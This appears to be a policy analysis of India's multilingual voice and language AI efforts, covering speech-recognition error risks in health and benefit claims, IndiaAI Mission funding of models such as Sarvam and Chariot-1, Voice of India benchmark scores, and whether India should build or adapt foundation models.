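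Word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition, counts these mistakes the same as any other. Dropping "no" from that eight-word sentence gives an error rate of 12.5%, the same as dropping "of", which does no harm. A system with a low average error rate can therefore still make a few dangerous errors.

Benefit claims have a similar problem. If speech recognition software records a worker's birth year as 1986 instead of 1966, an official who sees nothing obviously wrong with the form may reject a pension claim because the worker seems too young. The worker may learn of the refusal weeks later, and then has to prove that the software made the mistake. People who cannot read the form's language are the least able to catch the error before submitting the form.

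Nag has come closest to addressing medical errors with "Data Daan for Health", which he promoted in November 2026. It collects the everyday phrases people use for symptoms and matches them with medical terms (IANS's *Multilingual AI can improve access to medical information* (2026)). This should help when a patient describes pain in a regional idiom that makes no sense word for word, but it will do little about a misheard dose or a missing "no". For those, the software could repeat the critical details and ask the speaker to confirm them, though this would slow down the consultation.

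Nag has also argued that the acceptance of a voice system depends more on its audience than on absolute rankings, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Democracy Leveraging the Bhashini Stack*, an account of a February 2026 session. Audience acceptance is a reasonable standard for a public speech, where listeners can follow the meaning despite a clumsy sentence, but a poor one for medicine, where a patient may be happy with a fluent translation that is wrong. At the same session, Ghosh of Project Vaani recommended combining error rates with human judgement and feedback from the service in which people use the model.

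### The policy report and toolkit

The session launched a policy report and a developers' toolkit on voice technology, both released on 20 February 2026, according to Digital India's *Advancing Inclusive Voice Technologies in India* (2026). Researchers from Digital Futures Lab, Artpark and the law firm Trilegal wrote both with German government funding. Nag wrote the forewords and sat on the advisory board, but the recommendations are the researchers' own and do not bind the ministry.

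Kaur, Mathew and colleagues (2026), in *Building an Open and Responsible Voice Technology Ecosystem*, warned that organisations in India were using voice technology in healthcare, agriculture and criminal justice "without systematic risk assessment or mitigation". They cited research in which Hindi speech recognisers performed poorly for speakers from the north-east and south of the country. A national hospital such as AIIMS has many such speakers among its patients and surely its doctors.

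As a remedy, they propose that government contracts require testing and documentation, and that universities or civil society groups audit the systems. They suggest that Bhashini set the documentation standards. Bhashini also supplies the technology, so it would be writing rules for its own products, which makes the outside audits more important.

On consent, Kaur and colleagues want the government to support intermediaries who explain data requests in people's own languages. In the toolkit *Indic Voice Technologies For An Inclusive Digital India*, Desai, P and colleagues (2026) advise developers to explain how they will use, store and share a recording, and to obtain clear agreement, before collection starts. The Chinese company Baidu, for example, could not publicly release its recordings of 9,600 speakers because its agreements with them did not allow it, and it had no practical way to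 go back to thousands of people for permission afterwards.

People who use a government service may have less say than people who donate their voices. India's 2023 data protection law generally requires consent, with exceptions for some state functions and medical emergencies. The ministry should explain to the people it records how far those exceptions cover a recorded benefit claim or a routine hospital visit.

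Kaur and colleagues recommend that publicly funded datasets be open by default under "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who builds on the data to share the result on the same terms. They want to stop companies from turning a community's recordings into closed products. They say AI4Bharat already uses such licences, although the licence for its Shrutilipi radio dataset requires only credit. They concede that a research group currently has "no meaningful recourse" if a company ignores its licence, so the rule would mainly restrain companies that already respect licences.

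They propose that the government pay for the languages that private investors neglect, and pool its money with that of charities and businesses. Storage needs its own budget because research grants usually cover collecting speech recordings but not maintaining them. AudioSet, one audio collection they cite, takes up nearly 2.5 terabytes and contains about 52 million spoken words. A text collection less than a third of that size contains 153 billion words. Per word, the audio takes nearly 10,000 times as much space, although AudioSet also includes many sounds other than speech. When a grant ends, a university has to find money for storage elsewhere or move the recordings to a free host that may not last.

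## Indian language models and how they are tested

Research institutes built most of the models that Bhashini offers. Through the IndiaAI Mission, the government now also pays start-ups and universities to build foundation models, and Indian languages are one of its main reasons.

### Language as a condition of funding

In April 2025 Krishnan told a start-up conference how the policy had come about. He said the cost had at first raised doubts about whether India should build a large model at all. After consultations with experts, the consensus was that India should have a model "tailored to the country's unique needs", though not necessarily a large language model. He counted linguistic diversity, relevance across regions and uses in particular sectors among those needs, according to Outlook Business' *MeitY In Final Stages To Select LLMs For Govt Aid*.

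The government later put this more firmly. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), an unsigned note of 21 February, called for models that "must be trained on Indian languages, local data, and real-world contexts". Neither Krishnan nor the note set a minimum number of languages, and the funded models vary considerably in how many they cover.

When Krishnan spoke, the ministry had received about 67 proposals, 47 of them for what he called "reference models and LLM training". It first chose four teams, and had chosen 12 organisations by February 2026. In July Vaishnaw told parliament that the government had picked 20 proposals to support, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones (ANI, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). The mission had also approved 9.3 million hours on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, for 237 projects. That equals about 1,060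 chips running non-stop for a year, and leading foreign developers have clusters many times larger.

### Sarvam, BharatGen and Chariot-1

Vaishnaw's list included two language models from the start-up Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with more of them can generally do more but costs more to run. PIB valued the government's support for Sarvam, in money and computing, at 246.72 crore rupees (about 2.5 billion rupees).

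Sarvam also makes speech models. Saaras recognises speech in all 22 scheduled languages and can handle telephone audio and sentences that mix languages. Bulbul synthesises speech in 11 languages. According to Digital India, the Bhashini division has added Sarvam's open models, which anyone can download and run, to its platform. A department that already uses Bhashini can therefore try them without connecting to a new supplier.

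BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, is building what Vaishnaw called "multilingual foundation models". He gave no sizes or languages for them.

Krishnan launched the Chariot-1 models in New Delhi in November 2026. Chariot Artificial Intelligence, one of the first four teams, trained a language model and a speech synthesis model from scratch. The language model comes in three sizes, with 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters, according to Faisal (2026), *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*. The smaller ones can run on laptops and phones.

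Language models split text into fragments called tokens. Software designed mainly for English tends to split Indian words into many small tokens, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. Chariot's method, IndicShift, maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters, so the model can apply what it learns from one script to another. The ministry, rather than Krishnan, said that Chariot uses up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's GPT software (at best, 40% as many) for the same Indian text, and reported a 5% to 8% improvement on Indian languages for the same computing power (Prokerala, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

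Chariot-1 supports English and ten Indian languages, all of them large scheduled languages. It does not support Urdu, Assamese or any tribal language. In 2025, Krishnan said technology must reach small groups, and Chariot-1 does little for them.

### Krishnan's reasons

In a February 2026 interview with The Hindu, which LexisNexis reposted as *Major opportunities for AI in jobs and governance*, Krishnan said that smaller, specialised tools offered "more immediate, practical relevance" than AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. He thought useful agents were still far off. Agents have advanced quickly since then, but the case for small models doesn't depend on his forecast. A helpline that answers questions about crop subsidies needs to be cheap and accurate, and it doesn't need a model that can also write software.

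Choudhury and Tripathi report in *For Any Indian Foundational AI Model to Succeed, It Must Compete Globally* that by June Krishnan was giving two reasons for India to have its own foundation model. The first was representation, so that models reflect India's culture and languages, and the second was resilience, so that India does not become "overly dependent on models from a single country".

Resilience is the weaker argument for building a model from scratch, because India could also reduce its dependence on one country by using models from several countries. Representation depends mainly on Indian training data, which can also improve a foreign model.

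Krishnan refined the point about resilience on 4 August. "Sovereign has a particular context," he said, and "strategic autonomy" was the better term for India. He meant having enough domestic capability in key parts of AI while staying in trusted global supply chains, according to Rediff's *Why India Needs Strategic Autonomy In AI Ecosystem* (2026). This is a more realistic aim, because India still imports the advanced chips that train its models. His ministry still used the phrase "sovereign AI technologies" in its November statement on Chariot-1.

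Krishnan told Choudhury and Tripathi that an Indian foundation model "must compete on a global stage" in performance, usability and price as well as technology. He does not want people to use Indian models only out of patriotism. A small model could beat the largest American systems at a particular job, such as understanding a phone call in Odia, though it is unlikely to beat them at everything.

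The mission funds more than language models. Krishnan made this point when he launched Varya, a video generator with 14 billion parameters from the start-up Avataar.ai. He called it proof that "India won't be second to anybody" in such efforts, according to The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models*.

### The Voice of India benchmark

Speech recognition is the easiest area in which to compare Indian models with foreign ones, because a public benchmark, Voice of India, tests both on the same recordings. Josh Talks, an Indian online media company, built the benchmark with AI4Bharat and published the first results in February 2026, as The Mainstream's *Global AI systems face challenges understanding Indian languages and dialects* (2026) reported.

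Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Voice of India*. They recorded 36,691 people in unscripted, two-person telephone conversations in 15 languages, and kept 536 hours of speech. They divided the country into 139 regional clusters and took more speech from the more populous ones. Speakers used their own phones, often cheap ones on poor connections, so the recordings resemble the calls a government helpline would receive.

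The basic measure is word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken.

Suppose a caller says "please tell me the last date for the crop subsidy", which is ten words, and the software writes "please tell me last date for the crop city now". It left out one "the", wrote "city" for "subsidy", and added "now". Three errors in ten words is an error rate of 30%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words that nobody said. One OpenAI system scored 295.9% in Gujarati, or nearly three errors for every word spoken.

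Standard scoring of transcripts is unfair to Indian languages because many words have several correct spellings. A Hindi speaker may say "doctor", which one transcriber writes in Latin letters and another in Devanagari. Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026) explains that the benchmark accepts every valid form. It lists six spellings of "Amitabh" and eight of "Bachchan", so it accepts 48 transcripts of the actor's name.

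In the April results, Sarvam Audio had or tied for the lowest error rate in 12 of the 15 languages. It scored 5% in Hindi, compared with 6% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 33.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe. In Tamil, the three scored 14.2%, 15.7% and 64.2%. Gemini did best in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, which the Indian census groups under Hindi. No system had an error rate below 20%, a common threshold for practical use, in all 15 languages.

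Error rates depended on the speaker's location as much as on the language. Averaged over four systems, they ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. For Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, far from home, the rates were 55% to 65%. A migrant worker might need a government service in another state's language, and at those rates the systems would get more than half of the worker's words wrong.

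The organisers keep the main test recordings private so that developers cannot train on them. This seems to matter, because on FLEURS, a public test in which people read sentences aloud, GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 18.6% in Tamil, less than a third of its rate on the phone calls. Sarvam's rate was 14.2% on both.

The reference transcripts may be biased towards AI4Bharat's own recogniser, IndicConformer, in Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili. IndicConformer drafted the transcripts in those languages before people corrected them, and the checkers may have left plausible wording unchanged. It came first or second in those four languages and no higher than fourth in any other, but this could also be because fewer rivals support those four. The organisers could settle the question by having people transcribe a sample from scratch.

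### The August expansion and newer scores

On 4 August 2026, AI4Bharat and Josh Talks launched a broader version of Voice of India. It also covers large language models, documents in Indian scripts, safety, cultural appropriateness and Indian legal reasoning, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). Krishnan made his remarks about strategic autonomy at this launch. He also said India could lead the world in building AI applications. Rediff reported that the government was considering an AI law.

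Josh Talks published that month's scores in *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026). The table gives error rates, in percent, for eight of the 15 languages. Lower is better, and a dash means no score.

| System | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Malayalam | Urdu | Bhojpuri | Maithili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic-Transcribe-core (Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat) | 3.5 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 5.0 | 13.3 | 11.3 |
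| Saaras v3 (Sarvam) | 3.8 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 17.9 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 4.7 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.4 | 16.3 | 6.9 | 15.3 | 20.3 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 4.8 | 6.5 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 20.6 | – | 27.5 | – |
| IndicConformer (AI4Bharat) | 6.1 | 8.9 | 16.0 | 19.8 | 20.9 | 7.4 | 30.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT Realtime (OpenAI) | 10.3 | 15.8 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 37.6 | 39.7 | 31.2 | – |

Two Indian systems lead, beating Gemini by about one percentage point in Hindi but by six to nine points in Maithili. OpenAI's newer system is far better than the one in the April results, though still well behind.

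These figures aren't directly comparable with April's. IndicConformer's error rate in Maithili fell from 24.7% to 15.4%, and it improved in every other language too, which suggests that the organisers had revised their answer key. The table is also becoming outdated, because Google has released newer models than Gemini 3 Pro, and Sarvam AI directs developers to Saaras v4 on its documentation page *Saarika*. Chariot announced its own speech recogniser in October and said it was more accurate than every rival it had tested in ten Indian languages. Odisha Diary carried the company's release as *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026).

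AI4Bharat helped make both the leading model and the test, which weakens the platform's claim to be independent. Bodhan AI's *Indic-Transcribe-core* lists Gemini 3 Pro's error rate in Hindi as 9.3%, about twice the figure from Josh Talks. The choice of settings may explain the gap, but a buyer would do better to rely on scores from someone who doesn't sell or build a competing model.

Losing a "not" is dangerous in medical notes, and it is fairly common. Josh Talks checked 45,008 spoken negations and found that Microsoft's system dropped or replaced 16.7% of them. Sarvam Audio, the best of the seven systems compared, got 4.9% wrong.

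Other errors are easier to fix than they look. ElevenLabs, an American company, makes a speech recogniser that sometimes writes Urdu in the Hindi script. This happened in only 7% of Urdu segments but accounted for 52% of the system's Urdu word errors, according to Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026). Converting the script with software would cut the overall Urdu error rate by 7.6 percentage points.

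Indic-Transcribe-core, released in September (Sankrityayan, 2026, *Bodhan AI Releases Four Indic Models for OCR, Translation and Speech*), could be useful to Bhashini. It covers all 22 scheduled languages, English, Bhojpuri and the tribal language Bhili, and its licence lets government bodies host it for others without asking permission. But it often mistakes Bhojpuri, Maithili and Urdu for Hindi when the language isn't specified in advance, so a helpline would have to ask callers to choose their language first.

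### Whether to build or adapt

Krishnan has acknowledged "considerable debate" over whether India should build its own foundation model or use open ones and concentrate on applications. The case for using open models is strong because training a large model from scratch is expensive, foreign developers may overtake it within months, and the same money could pay for collecting speech in small languages or testing government helplines. Krishnan expects applications to create the most jobs.

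The speech results support this view more than the rankings suggest. Indic-Transcribe-core, which has only 1.2 billion parameters, was the most accurate system in the August table, ahead of Sarvam's. Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat built it using Indian data and expertise on top of Canary, a model from the American chip company NVIDIA.

Krishnan's main reply is that models open today may not stay open. That is true of future versions, but nobody can take back a copy that India has already downloaded. An adapted model would keep working but slowly fall behind the best models. The danger is greater for services that reach a foreign company's model over the internet, because the company can suddenly raise the price or cut off access.

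Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's co-founder, made a broader case for domestic models in November 2026. He compared India's use of ChatGPT to colonial trade, when India exported cotton and imported cloth. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He argued that Indians' questions leave the country and help train foreign models, which then improve and attract more users. He also said AI for India has to be native to Indian languages, since almost 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language.

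Raghavan has an obvious commercial interest, but the worry about data is reasonable. It is mainly a reason to run models in India, whoever trained them. Sarvam now offers something close to this with Token Factory, which gives developers access to its own and foreign models. The company promotes the service as a way to run models on chips in India.

The best technical argument for building a model from scratch is probably that developers can choose how it splits text into tokens. They make this choice before training and it is difficult to change later, so an adapted model usually inherits a tokenizer designed for other languages. If Chariot's saving continues in ordinary use, a service with millions of users could recover part of the training cost.

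The amount the government could recover from its support for Sarvam depends on how much the company's models are used. If a Sarvam model saved a tenth of a rupee per question compared with an adapted model, the government would need nearly 25 billion questions to recover its support. If the saving were one rupee, it would need 2.5 billion. By December 2026, Bhashini had run all its models about 11 billion times.

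A fair experiment would give two teams the same budget and the same Indian data. One team would adapt the best open model and the other would train its own, and both models would answer real questions from government services in large and small languages. The experiment should measure the cost of each correct answer. AI4Bharat already runs a simpler comparison, described in its *Indic LLM-Arena*, in which people see answers from two unnamed models side by side. This shows which answers people prefer, but not which are correct.

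The ministry could test resilience, which accuracy tests don't measure, by switching off the foreign model in a working service for a day. It would record how long staff take to replace the model and how many more questions the service answers incorrectly. If an adapted open model on Indian servers can replace it, India already has much of the autonomy Krishnan wants. The case for paying for an Indian-trained model would be much stronger if it were the only adequate replacement.
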